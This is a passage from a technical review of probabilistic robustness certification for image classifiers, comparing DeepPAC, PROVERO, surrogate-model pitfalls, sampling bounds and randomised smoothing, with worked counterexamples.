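| 10 classes | 8/255 | 29 of 50 | 1,747 seconds |
| 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 10 of 50 | 782 seconds |
| 1,000 classes | 8/255 | 6 of 50 | 778 seconds |

DeepPAC used 121,600 samples per image. This total matches six rounds of 20,000 samples for stepwise splitting plus a final 1,600, just above the 1,582 that the simple formula requires for the margin at ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001. If the samples were divided this way, nearly all of them were used to fit the surrogate and little more than 1% to obtain the guarantee.

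Li and colleagues conclude that DeepPAC needs less time and fewer samples than PROVERO. Their figures for PROVERO, averages of 737,297 and 722,979 samples, come from Baluta and colleagues, who tested it on two other photograph classifiers with different settings and a different distance measure. The comparison therefore gives only a rough idea of how the two methods differ in time and samples, and it does not show how many of the 50 photographs PROVERO would have accepted.

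In the ten-class test, DeepPAC failed to certify 20 photographs on the first network and 21 on the second. PGD found only one adversarial input for each network, so at least 19 photographs on the first and 20 on the second had neither a certificate nor a known adversarial input.

DeepPAC may have been too strict, in which case many of the uncertified photographs could be strictly robust at this radius. A photograph has 150,528 pixel values, and small errors in the coefficients add up when DeepPAC pushes every pixel to its limit. A poor fit also widens the margin. Alternatively, the attack may have been too weak, and a better one would have found more failures. Both networks had trained on PGD attacks, which makes them more likely to withstand that method. On MNIST, ERAN's lower bound could help decide between explanations like these. That bound was not available for these photographs because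 Li and colleagues knew of no support in ERAN for ImageNet networks.

Li and colleagues don't report results from running the networks on the images that maximise the surrogates, which would have taken little compute. The ImageNet experiment therefore shows that DeepPAC can handle large networks, but not that its verdicts on them are accurate. DeepPAC certified 30 of the 50 photographs, which doesn't imply that the other 20 were unsafe.

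The counts in the 1,000-class test may be lower for more than one reason. There are more wrong labels that could outscore the correct one, which makes robustness harder to achieve. DeepPAC also switched to the untargeted score difference, which an affine function fits less well. Because both changed together, these figures don't show how much of the drop from 30 to 10 is due to the network and how much to the surrogate.

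On Baidu's image service, the surrogate's maximising image changed the top label, although the test covered only one picture. The new label was "sky", which may not be an error for a picture of a dandelion against the sky. Li and colleagues point out that the service can return several correct labels for one picture, such as "dandelion" and "plant". They suggest testing instead whether the combined score of the correct labels stays above some threshold.

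### Later comparisons

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison of DeepPAC with PROVERO. *TrajPAC* adapts DeepPAC to a different task, and Dietrich and colleagues compare guarantees about the motion of controlled systems, using neither tool. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats the published result but wrongly credits DeepPAC with a "larger verification radius" than both ERAN and PROVERO. DeepPAC's radii were larger than ERAN's but much smaller than PROVERO's, and the claim that DeepPAC is more accurate was based entirely on its smaller radii.

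*CAPM* (2024), which presents a faster verifier for a common type of image network, provides some independent support for the general point that random sampling cannot replace a proof of strict robustness. It includes experiments intended to show that random trials (Monte Carlo simulation) cannot settle verification problems.

The closest thing to a replication covers only PROVERO and comes from a different group from the one behind DeepPAC. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how often a network gives a different label after a compiler rewrites it to run faster, which may change its rounding errors. To compare their sampling test with PROVERO's, they also searched for the largest radius at which a compiled network keeps the original label on nearly all random perturbations. With matching numerical settings, PROVERO's procedure needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as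 theirs.

Li, Zhang and colleagues state that a verdict covers the chosen distribution of inputs, not every input. Their controls showed that the radius mostly reflects the original network's sensitivity to noise, so a small radius isn't evidence of a compiler error. To test the compiler, they ran the original and compiled versions of the network on the same random images and counted how often the labels differed.

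## When does a learned model give false assurance?

A DeepPAC certificate gives false assurance if a user concludes from it that no image in the ball fails. The certificate limits only the share of failures, and that limit may well be correct. But the main argument for the method is that its radii track the strict radius, which requires the surrogate to predict the network's scores on unsampled images. It is easy to construct a network for which this prediction fails.

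### Ten pixels

This hypothetical network does not come from any of the papers. Its score difference depends on ten chosen pixels of the 784 in an MNIST digit, and there is one wrong label. The score difference is +1 if each of the ten pixels rises by more than r/2, half the largest allowed change, and −1 otherwise.

A tester draws each pixel's change uniformly between −r and r, so any one pixel rises by more than r/2 with probability 1/4. All ten do so with probability 4^−10, or about one in a million. The chance that at least one of 10,000 samples lands in the failing region is 1 − (1 − 4^−10)^10,000, or 0.95%. Otherwise the network passes both tests:

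- The pass-or-fail test finds 10,000 correct labels, which excludes a failure rate above 0.07% at 99.9% confidence.
- DeepPAC records a score difference of −1 for every sample. The best affine fit is the constant −1, its margin is zero, and −1 + 0 is negative, so DeepPAC certifies the ball.

Both guarantees are true because the network fails on far less than 0.07% of the ball. But anyone who knows the ten pixels can make the network fail at will, and the strict safe radius is r/2, half of what DeepPAC certified.

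The surrogate's candidate attack fails because every pixel coefficient is zero. DeepPAC's rule lowers a pixel when its coefficient is zero, which produces an image that the network labels correctly. If rounding errors gave the coefficients random signs instead, all ten pixels would move up only once in 1,024 attempts. It takes 7.2 million samples to have a 99.9% chance of hitting the region, and 7.6 trillion with twenty pixels instead of ten.

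Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly this function, although someone who tampers with the training data can train a network to respond to a small pattern of bright pixels (a "backdoor"). Narrow regions of unexpected behaviour also occur without tampering. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) reports one in a network for aircraft collision avoidance. The paper's algorithm follows a straight line through the input space and computes every point at which a ReLU node switches between its two cases. Between two neighbouring points the network is affine, so its values at those points determine its values between them. On a line along which only the distance to an oncoming aircraft varied, the algorithm found a stretch where the network's advisory was a strong left turn, inside a longer stretch where it was a weak one. The sample points used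 for comparison missed it. A denser sample would have found it on this single line, but a ball in 784 dimensions has far more room for such regions.

### The corners of the ball

An affine surrogate reaches its maximum at a corner of the ball, which is 28r from the original image in Euclidean distance. A random image is typically farther from that corner than the original is, at about 32r, and the nearest of 10,000 random images is usually about 30r away. A small margin therefore shows that the surrogate fits well where random images fall, but it does not bound the residual at the corners, where attackers look.

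One ReLU node can make the two regions behave differently. Suppose that the score difference is

Δ(x) = −1 + max(0, ū − 4),

where ū is the average change of the 784 pixels in grey levels. Raising every pixel by 5 brings the score difference to 0, so the strict safe radius is 5. At radius 40, the average change of a random image has a standard deviation of only 0.82 grey levels, and the chance that any of 10,000 samples gets past the bend at 4 is below 1%. The fitted surrogate is again the constant −1 with a margin of zero. DeepPAC certifies radius 40, eight times the strict radius. The averaging network of the previous section had no such bend.

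A small change to this network would make the failure easy to find. If the flat part rose even slightly with each pixel, every coefficient of the surrogate would be positive, and the image that maximises the surrogate would have all pixels raised by 40. Running the network once on that image would expose the error, although the certificate doesn't require this check.

The absolute size of a margin can also be misleading, because the scores of random images vary little. In the averaging network, the score differences of 10,000 random images all lie within about 0.08r of −b. A constant surrogate of −b would therefore have a margin of only 0.08r and support a certificate up to a radius of about 12b, although an attacker succeeds at radius b. A tester should compare the margin with the spread of the sampled score differences. If the two are about equal, the surrogate contains no information about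 which pixels matter.

A large margin is more informative. If DeepPAC's full linear programme returns a margin of 9.8, as in the two-input example, then every affine function within the coefficient limits differs from the network by at least 9.8 on some sampled image. The sampled images prove that the network is not close to affine on the ball, so this conclusion needs no confidence level. A large margin from a fresh sample proves only that one particular surrogate differs from the network by that much on an actual image, and a better fit may exist. A large margin does not mean that the network makes errors in either case.

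### An accurate surrogate with the wrong failure rate

Engineers used surrogates to estimate failure probabilities long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Without a surrogate, each sample in the estimate may require a full simulation of a structure or a chemical process. *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) gives a rule of thumb that a reasonable estimate needs at least ten observed failures, which means about ten million simulations if the system fails once in a million. The usual shortcut is to fit a polynomial surrogate to a small number of simulations and then count how often it predicts failure on a very large sample, which takes hardly any time.

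Li and Xiu argue that this count can be wrong "no matter how accurate the surrogate model is". In their notation, a system fails when a function g is negative, which is the opposite of the sign convention for score differences. Their first example is a system with g = 0 for every input, which never fails. The surrogate −1/N differs from g by 1/N at every input, so the error can be made as small as one likes by increasing N. But the surrogate is always negative, so the estimated failure probability is 1 for every N. With the surrogate sin(kZ)/N, where Z is the random input, the estimate is about 1/2.

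In the second example, Z is uniform between −1 and 1, and g is −1 for negative Z and 0 for positive Z. The true failure probability is 1/2. The surrogate is a sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family for approximating functions on this interval. Its mean squared error goes to zero as the number of terms grows, but a polynomial cannot reproduce the jump at Z = 0 and oscillates around the correct values. For positive Z, where the correct value is 0, the polynomial is below zero about half the time, and the surrogate wrongly predicts failure. This adds about 1/4 to the estimated failure probability, which stays near 3/4 however many terms the sum has.

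The failure probability depends only on the sign of g, and where g is close to zero a tiny error can change the sign. In both examples g is exactly zero for at least half of all inputs, which real systems seldom are. Write g_N for the surrogate. For any δ > 0, the error in the failure probability is at most

P( |g| ≤ δ ) + P( |g − g_N| > δ ).

A better surrogate reduces the second term but cannot change the first, which depends on how often the system comes close to failure. If the system rarely does, an accurate surrogate gives an accurate failure probability, so Li and Xiu's argument applies only to some systems.

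DeepPAC's margin protects against this mistake. Suppose a network's score difference is exactly 0 on the whole ball, so every image is a tie and counts as a failure, and the surrogate is −1/N. The residual is then 1/N on every image, so the margin is also 1/N, and the surrogate plus the margin is 0. Because this is not negative, DeepPAC does not issue a certificate. A tester who counted failures on the surrogate without adding a margin would find none.

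The margin doesn't protect against failures that are rarer than the error rate. For the ten-pixel network, the score difference is −1 almost everywhere, and the constant surrogate has a root-mean-square error of 2 × √(4^−10) = 1/512, or about 0.002, which is an excellent fit by the usual measures. But the surrogate's failure probability is 0, while the network's is about one in a million, which could matter a great deal if the system runs a million times a day.

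It also matters where one fits the surrogate. In the first-order reliability method, a standard technique in structural engineering, the engineer first searches for the most probable failure and fits a linear function around that point. Li and Xiu report that this method is generally considered very effective when the system is only weakly nonlinear. DeepPAC fits its surrogate to random images instead. A tester who wanted to copy the engineers would need an attack to find a failure first, and an attack that follows gradients would not find one in the ten-pixel network, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere. (Li and Xiu propose a different remedy, in which the real system replaces the surrogate on samples close to the boundary.)

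### Learning a model or sampling the system

*Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of estimating the probability of an event, such as a protocol failing to deliver a message, giving each the same amount of time. The first learns a model of the system in the form of a discrete-time Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the probability of the event in that chain. The second runs the system many times and counts how often the event happens.

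Wang and colleagues used two algorithms to learn chains from repeated runs. The first, AALERGIA, arranges the recorded runs in a tree and merges two nodes if they end in the same observation and similar things happened after them. The second, which Wang and colleagues developed, is a genetic algorithm. It generates many ways of merging the nodes, combines and mutates the best ones, and scores each chain by how probable it makes the recorded runs, minus a penalty for every extra state.

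Wang and colleagues compared direct sampling with two learning algorithms, AALERGIA and a genetic algorithm, on randomly generated chains and on benchmark protocols and circuits from PRISM, a widely used model checker. They knew the true probabilities, so they could compute relative errors, with time limits from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. They found direct sampling "significantly more accurate" than either learning algorithm, and the genetic algorithm usually did better than AALERGIA. Learning worked well for small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but for some larger benchmarks the results were far from the true probabilities. In some cases the error went up and down as the data grew, which would leave a user unsure which result to trust.

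One benchmark is a protocol by which a group of computers elects a leader. The true probability of electing one within L rounds jumps as L increases. The learned chain produced a smooth curve that was badly wrong for L = 3, 4 and 5, while direct sampling agreed with the true values. An affine surrogate makes a similar error when it averages over a bend. In another benchmark, the event was so rare that it was unlikely to appear in the recorded runs, and the learned chains gave it a probability of zero. Wang and colleagues point out that direct sampling is ineffective for this event too, as it is for the ten-pixel network.

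Wang and colleagues also studied two kinds of system for which they considered repeated sampling infeasible, and learned a chain from one long recording instead. The first kind was random networks like those biologists use to model how genes regulate each other. They compared the long-run probability of each state in the learned chain with the true probability. The mean squared errors ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and they describe the learned models as reasonably precise.

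These errors look larger when compared with the probabilities themselves. The ten-gene network has 1,024 states, so the average long-run probability is just under 0.001. With 15,000 observations, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 0.00025, or 25% of that average. For the five-gene network, which has only 32 states, the error with the same amount of data was about 4% of its average.

The second was a water-treatment testbed, where Wang and colleagues learned chains for three of about 50 sensors. On 7,000 readings from another day, the chains gave the next reading an average probability above 0.97 for two sensors and 0.99 for the third. As they note, the readings change slowly and smoothly. A chain that nearly always predicts "no change" would do well on this test, so the result gives little information about rare and dangerous events.

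Sampling unsurprisingly won the comparison, which was about the probability of an event, something sampling estimates directly. The result counts against using a surrogate to estimate a failure rate when the real system takes little compute to run, as most image classifiers do. It doesn't contradict the evidence that DeepPAC's radii are closer to the strict radius than PROVERO's. With a learned chain, one can also answer questions about infinitely long runs, which no finite sample can settle, and check a new property without sampling again.

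A follow-up by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, calls the learned chain a "proof obligation", meaning that the property holds if the chain is correct. If the model checker finds a violation in the chain, they use a statistical test to limit the probability that the violation is spurious. If it finds none, the conclusion that the property holds still depends on the chain. In DeepPAC, too, candidate counterexamples can be tested, but certificates depend on the learned model.

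### Is a network nearly affine around an image?

Li and colleagues chose affine surrogates on the grounds that real networks are close to affine in small balls, and they can answer examples like the ten-pixel network with the same argument. If a network is nearly affine on the whole ball, including the corners, the surrogate's prediction there will be close to correct. But whether a radius of 4 or 8 grey levels is small enough depends on the network.

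*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) claims "ample empirical evidence" that networks are locally linear. It reproduces plots of the decision boundary around random CIFAR-10 images. Each plot shows a plane through the image, with one axis in the direction of a gradient attack and the other in a random direction. The boundaries look approximately straight. Each plot includes the direction that matters most to an attacker, but covers only two of the 3,072 input dimensions.

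Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, give more direct evidence on how the fit worsens with distance. They compared the last hidden layer of a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with its tangent approximation, the affine function that has the same value and slope at the original image. They measured the difference in random directions and in attack directions, using the latter as a stand-in for the directions where the approximation is worst. Networks trained to resist attacks stayed close to the approximation even in the attack directions, up to roughly the size of the attacks used in training. An ordinary network departed from it much more. Attacks are designed to cause errors, not to maximize departures from linearity, so the approximation may be even worse in other directions.

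The training method also matters in other measurements. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) compares a network's loss, the quantity that training minimises, with its tangent approximation in the ball. The loss was more linear in networks trained against attacks with more steps. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) takes two random perturbations of an image and a random point between them, then squares the gap between the loss at that point and the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average squared gap was about a hundred times smaller for two robustly trained networks than for an ordinary one, so a typical gap was about ten times smaller. But because the perturbations are random, this test, like DeepPAC's margin, gives almost no information about the corners.

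Sotoudeh and Thakur, whose algorithm computes the bends exactly, tested a well-known explanation of adversarial examples, which assumes that networks are close to linear around natural images. They rejected this assumption on several networks, but found much less non-linearity in networks trained with DiffAI, a method that uses a verifier's bounds during training. They also examined much larger distances by averaging the gradient along the straight path from a black image to a test image, a common way to find which pixels influenced a label. If a network were affine along the path, its gradient would be the same everywhere on it and a single point would give the right answer. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the standard approximation had errors of 25% to 45%, even though it uses many points.

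DeepPAC's published results on colour photographs come mostly from the kind of network that suits it best. Li and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were trained against PGD attacks, and such networks tend to be closest to affine, at least up to the size of those attacks. The three residual networks were trained against changes of up to 8 grey levels, but at the main settings eight of DeepPAC's fifteen radii for them were larger than 8. The measurements of Roth and colleagues do not show that an affine fit still holds at such distances. The best evidence on undefended networks comes from the MNIST benchmark.

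The effect of architecture on the fit is harder to determine. For five images, DeepPAC's average radius was 9.8 on the 18-layer residual network, 9.2 on the 50-layer one and 8.4 on the 152-layer one, but the order varied from image to image. A smaller radius could mean that the deeper network is more nonlinear inside the ball, or that it is less robust. A better test would divide the margin by the spread of the sampled score differences and plot the result against the radius for each network.

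A more flexible surrogate would fit a curved function better, and Li and colleagues plan to try more complex ones. But a quadratic surrogate for an MNIST digit has 308,505 coefficients per wrong label instead of 785, so it needs at least that many samples to determine them all. Finding its maximum over the ball is also NP-hard in general. Even then, a quadratic surrogate could capture a bend in the function only if the samples reached it. On the ten-pixel network, a quadratic surrogate fitted to enough samples to determine its coefficients, but none in the failing region, would still be the constant −1.

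## Which robustness claims call for which guarantee?

A robustness claim may be about how often sensor noise will cause an error, or about whether an attacker could cause one at all. The first concerns a share of inputs and the second concerns the single worst input, so good evidence for one can be nearly useless for the other.

### Random disturbance

Cameras in cars and scanners in hospitals add noise that nobody designed to cause harm. If the tester knows the distribution of that noise, the robustness claim is about the failure rate under that distribution, and pass-or-fail tests on samples from it bound the rate directly. A surrogate is unnecessary and would only make the tester reject some networks with acceptable failure rates.

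In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from medical images, where the noise varies with each hospital's equipment. Suppose one network is strictly robust on 80% of images, but random noise often makes it misclassify the other 20%. They would prefer a network that classifies correctly under 95% of random perturbations across all images, even if it is strictly robust on far fewer of them. If noise made the first network misclassify the other 20% half the time, that network would misdiagnose 10% of patients, compared with 5% for the second.

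The permitted error rate should depend on how often the system runs. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108 million in 1,000 hours. If the noise were independent from picture to picture, a failure rate of 1% would mean an error about every three seconds. To claim with 99.9% confidence that the system averages at most one error in 1,000 hours, the tester would need about 746 million samples without an error. Baluta and colleagues cite proposals for road-safety standards to require sufficiently low failure rates from a car's perception system.

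The tester also has to define a failure. Wang, Webb and Rainforth distinguish three common definitions, in which the network fails if its label for the altered image differs from its label for the original, from the true label of the original, or from the true label of the altered image. Under the first definition, a network that gives every image the same label never fails, even when that label is wrong. The third is closest to what a user cares about, but testers seldom have true labels for altered images. For small changes, such as 4 grey levels in an image of a seven, the second is a good substitute because the true label stays the same.

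### The choice of test distribution

Even the shape of the noise distribution can change the result. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 229 networks. One of these, an 18-layer network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, kept the correct label 76.2% of the time under uniform noise of nominal size 0.08 (about 20 grey levels, if pixel values run from 0 to 1). Under Gaussian and Laplace noise of the same nominal size, it did so 61.9% and 61.0% of the time. Noise of the same nominal size need not be equally strong, which may explain much of the difference, but a tester who reported only the size would hide that difference.

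For natural corruptions such as fog, blur and rotation, the tester can draw a type and a severity at random, and the guarantee then applies to the average error rate over the mixture. If ten types are equally likely and the average error rate is 1%, the network could fail on 10% of foggy images and on no others. A tester who cares about each type should test each one separately, at a significance level of η/10 to keep the same overall confidence.

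The samples can also be the outputs of an attack. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a calibration set to test whether a network's population risk under a given attack is below a limit α. If the risk is above α, the network passes the test with probability less than ζ. This is a sample-level guarantee, and it covers only attackers who use the tested attack. It doesn't bound the success rate of a stronger attack.

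Deployment inputs seldom follow the test distribution exactly. The total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions, Λ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. If the failure rate is at most ε under the test distribution, it is at most ε + Λ in deployment. For example, if the failure rate is 1% under the test distribution and the distance is 2%, the failure rate in deployment is at most 3%.

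For images, this bound is often useless. Suppose a tester samples uniform noise of up to 40 grey levels on an MNIST digit, but the real noise reaches 40.4. The larger ball has about 2,400 times the volume of the smaller one, so nearly all of its images lie outside the tested ball, and Λ is about 0.9996. Under this bound, the test gives almost no information about the failure rate under the real noise. That rate probably changes little between 40 and 40.4, but this is an assumption about the network, and avoiding such assumptions was the appeal of the sampling guarantee.

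Another bound uses the ratio of the two distributions. If no input is more than c times as likely in deployment as in testing, the deployment failure rate is at most cε. This works well for mixtures, and in the example with ten types of corruption, c is 10 on a day when every picture is foggy. The bound doesn't help when the noise level changes, because testing at 40.4 and deploying at 40 already gives a c of about 2,400. A tester who is unsure of the noise level should therefore test several levels, including the highest one expected.

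Wang, Webb and Rainforth give similar advice. They think that one usually can't model the disturbances in deployment accurately, and that the distribution should instead put some probability on every disturbance of concern. In their experiments, networks trained on stronger noise than they were later tested on generally did well. This is encouraging evidence about training, but it doesn't show that a guarantee for one distribution holds for another.

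### An attacker who searches

An attacker who always submits the same misclassified image makes that image far more likely than it was in testing, so neither bound helps. A claim of robustness to this attacker has to hold for the worst image in the ball.

A low failure rate limits an attacker who can only guess. If 1% of the ball fails, an attacker who tries random images needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success. If one image in a million fails, 1,000 attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of success. But attackers can usually do better than guess. Under uniform noise of size 0.03, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in PRBench kept the correct label 97.64% of the time, yet AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

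A surrogate gives the tester an image to try and an estimate of the strict radius. That estimate can be much closer to the true value than a sample-level radius that is twenty times too large. But a DeepPAC certificate still allows failures on a share ε of the ball, and an attacker will look for those images. The certificate is therefore useful evidence about an attacker's chances, but it doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail.

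Only sound verification rules out every attack in the ball, apart from rounding errors. If the verifier runs out of time, the tester can still report the surrogate's estimate and the attacks that failed, including how many steps and restarts they used. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that the network is hard to attack, but a better attack could still succeed.

Even a verified ball guarantees robustness only against an attacker who stays inside it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an adversary need not stay within the fixed distance of the original image that a verifier checks. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change many pixels by far more than a certified radius.

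### A base classifier for randomised smoothing

Baluta and colleagues anticipate the objection that only the nearest failure matters, because an attacker will exploit the model's weakest point. They respond with randomised smoothing, a defence that turns a low failure rate into strict robustness.

Smoothing starts from an existing network, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, runs the base classifier on every noisy copy and outputs the most common label. Let p be the probability of that label under the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier's label stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

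R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable stays below with probability p. (A more general formula, which *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives, also uses the probability q of the second most common label: R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). It gives the same radius when the second label takes all the remaining probability.)

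The proof compares the base classifier with the least favourable one that has the same p. For the least favourable classifier, a plane separates the noisy copies that get the right label from the rest. If p is 0.99, the plane lies 2.33 standard deviations from the image. Moving the image straight towards the plane lowers the share of copies that get the right label, which falls to one half only when the image reaches the plane. With any other boundary and the same p, the share after a move of the same length is at least as high.

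Computing p exactly is infeasible, so the tester estimates it. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which uses smoothing to protect the digital fingerprints that identify copies of an image, sets out the standard procedure:

1. Draw a first batch of noisy copies and find the most common label.
2. Draw a second, independent batch and count how often the same label appears.
3. Use the exact binomial bound to compute a lower limit on p at the chosen confidence.
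4. If the limit is above 1/2, report the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The fresh batch in the second step has the same purpose as DeepPAC's fresh sample for the margin.

The third step uses the same evidence as a pass-or-fail test would. If all of 688 noisy copies get the same label, then with 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.99 and the certified radius is 2.33σ. These runs show only that the base classifier gives a different label to at most 1% of noisy copies, but they also show that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within 2.33σ of the original. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius grows only to 3.81σ.

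DeepPAC requires the tester to bound the difference between the surrogate and the network. Smoothing avoids this step because the user runs the certified classifier itself. A small gap remains, because the theorem concerns exact probabilities and the deployed program estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies. At the edge of the certified radius, the correct label may win only just over half of the copies, so an attacker who cannot change the label may still be able to make the program abstain.

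*Robust Privacy* (2026) argues that a tester who reports certified radii must also count abstentions, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. The certificate shows only that the predicted label is stable, not that it is correct, so the tester also has to check accuracy on labelled images.

The main disadvantages of smoothing are the computation it requires and the size of the noise. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies per photograph, which amounts to over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. *RRISE* proposes a surrogate that estimates the radius instead. This reintroduces a stand-in, whose estimates need their own guarantee.

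The certified radius is a Euclidean distance, so if an attacker can change every pixel, the guarantee covers only a small change to each. With noise of 64 grey levels and 688 unanimous copies, the radius is about 149. This protects an MNIST digit against a change of up to 5.3 grey levels in every pixel. For a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, it protects against a change of only 0.4 grey levels in each value.

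An error in the code can also make a certificate wrong. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audited the released code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method that discards noisy copies on which the network is unsure. The code computed the winning label's share of the copies it kept, but the proof requires the label's share of all copies. Suppose the code keeps 6,000 of 10,000 copies and labels 5,900 of them "seven". That label's share is 98.3% of the kept copies but 59% of all copies. Ignoring sampling error, the code would give a radius of 2.13σ when the correct radius is 0.23σ.

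Suppose an engineer must choose a base classifier from the pair that Baluta and colleagues use to contrast the distance to the nearest failure with the share of failures. The first classifier's nearest failure is farther away, but it misclassifies most of the surrounding region, so its smoothed version gives the wrong label. The second misclassifies only a small part of the region, so its smoothed version gives the right label. If the second mislabels 2% of noisy copies, its smoothed version has a certified radius of up to 2.05σ, however close the nearest failure is.

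For this choice, the distance to the nearest failure would mislead a tester: following strict radii, or DeepPAC's approximation of them, would mean picking the first classifier. The formula for R contains the failure rate but not the distance to the nearest failure, so the argument of Baluta and colleagues is right here. Applying it requires measuring the failure rate over many images and under the smoothing noise, not under uniform noise in a cube. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that the share of images with a correct, certified label drops sharply if the base classifier was trained only on clean images.

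### A whole population of inputs

The manufacturer of a classifier would like to claim that the classifier is robust around the images it will be given, not just around one of them. No classifier can be robust around every possible image unless it gives them all the same label, because a chain of small changes connects any image to any other.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, therefore consider only predictions to which the network assigns a high probability. They sample images from the data distribution and record the label's probability and the distance to the nearest image with a different label for each one. The distance comes from a robustness oracle, which can be any procedure that returns such a distance. If the claim is that predictions with a label probability of at least t are robust up to a distance d, a counterexample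 is an image with a label probability of at least t and a distance below d.

Blohm and colleagues want a guarantee for every pair of d and t at once, so that they can choose the pair after seeing the results. They use an ε-net, a sample that includes at least one point from every region of a given kind whose probability is at least ε. The regions here are rectangular corners of a plot of distance against label probability. The plot always has two dimensions, so the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of pixels or labels. For ε = 0.0001 and 99% confidence, they need 989,534 samples, roughly twenty times as many as an ordinary pass-or-fail test would need for a single pair fixed in advance.

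If the sample contains no counterexample, at most a share ε of all inputs are counterexamples. If at least a share q of inputs have a label probability of t or more, then at most ε/q of the predictions on those inputs have a failure closer than d. Blohm and colleagues use q = 0.01, which gives an error rate of 1%. To assess a new image, the user finds its label probability and takes the smallest distance among sampled images with at least that probability. The method gives no such bound for the highest label probabilities, because too few sampled images reach them.

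What the certificate means depends on the oracle. With a sound verifier, the certificate is about strict robustness on most inputs. With PGD, it shows only that this version of PGD rarely finds an adversarial example at a smaller distance. Blohm and colleagues used a verifier on MNIST networks with up to 1.7 million parameters, with 31,635 samples and an error rate of 5%. They used PGD on the CIFAR-10 networks, which had up to 9.5 million parameters.

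Blohm and colleagues checked the guarantees on unseen images in 230 runs on 40 networks, and 211 were consistent with them. At 99% confidence, a few of the 19 exceptions are expected by chance. They trace many of the others to particular splits of the data. A likely cause is that they lacked a million independent images and instead added Gaussian noise to a smaller validation set. A million noisy copies of a few thousand digits carry much less information about new digits than a million independent images would.

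They also derive what happens if the sampled distribution differs from the true one by a total variation distance Λ. The error rate then rises from ε/q to

(ε + Λ)/(q − Λ).

With ε = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, a distance of 0.001 raises the bound on the error rate from 1% to 12%, and a distance of 0.005 raises it above 100%. The proof requires only the distributions of the two recorded numbers to be close, which is an easier condition to meet than closeness between the distributions of the images. A tester who wants to claim an error rate of 1% for rare, highly confident predictions still needs an almost perfect sample.

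Exact methods for global robustness avoid this problem, but Blohm and colleagues report that these methods are limited to networks with only hundreds of parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues instead propose drawing inputs from a probabilistic program, which generates new examples of a class by choosing random values for its parts and the relations between them. Drawing uniformly from all possible images would be pointless because nearly all of them look like static. With the program, the tester can draw as many independent inputs as needed, but the certificate covers the digits the program generates, which may differ from those that people write.

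Li, Zhao and colleagues also allow some failures in each ball. They set a threshold t for the failure rate around an input and plot the share of inputs that meet it as t varies, which they call the cumulative robustness curve. At t = 0, the curve gives the share of inputs with no failures nearby, except failures with zero probability. They justify a positive threshold partly by arguing that smoothing can protect a network whose failures are rare enough.

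To estimate very small failure rates quickly, they assume that the score differences in a ball follow a normal distribution, then calibrate the results with multi-level splitting. The assumption is plausible if many pixels each have a small effect. It fails badly for the network with ten decisive pixels, whose score difference takes only two values. A normal distribution fitted to the score differences would put the failure boundary 512 standard deviations from the mean, so the estimated failure rate would be practically zero, while the true rate is one in a million.

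### The dispute over probabilistic robustness

Researchers disagree about whether a low failure rate, usually called probabilistic robustness, is an acceptable goal. Wang, Webb and Rainforth argue that robustness on all inputs is rarely achievable, and that a measure based on the worst image in each ball ignores how the network performs on the other images in the ball. They also found that worst-case robustness generalizes poorly to new images. Their network trained against PGD withstood the attack on 67.3% of CIFAR-10 training images but only 40.1% of test images. Under random noise, the gap between training and test images was at most about 8 percentage points for any network. They describe their measure as complementary and "not a replacement for adversarial risk".

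Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, considers worst-case training overly conservative and presents probabilistic robustness as a bridge between average and worst-case performance. One such measure counts the images for which the model correctly labels at least 99% of the ball. In PRBench, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network met this standard on 89.8% of the images it had classified correctly, although AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. Because even this undefended network nearly satisfies the measure, it does little to connect average performance to worst-case performance.

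Baluta and colleagues add that the nearest failure is hard to find and that attack-based estimates change with every new attack. These are good reasons to report the failure rate as well, but it is still not an answer to a question about attackers.

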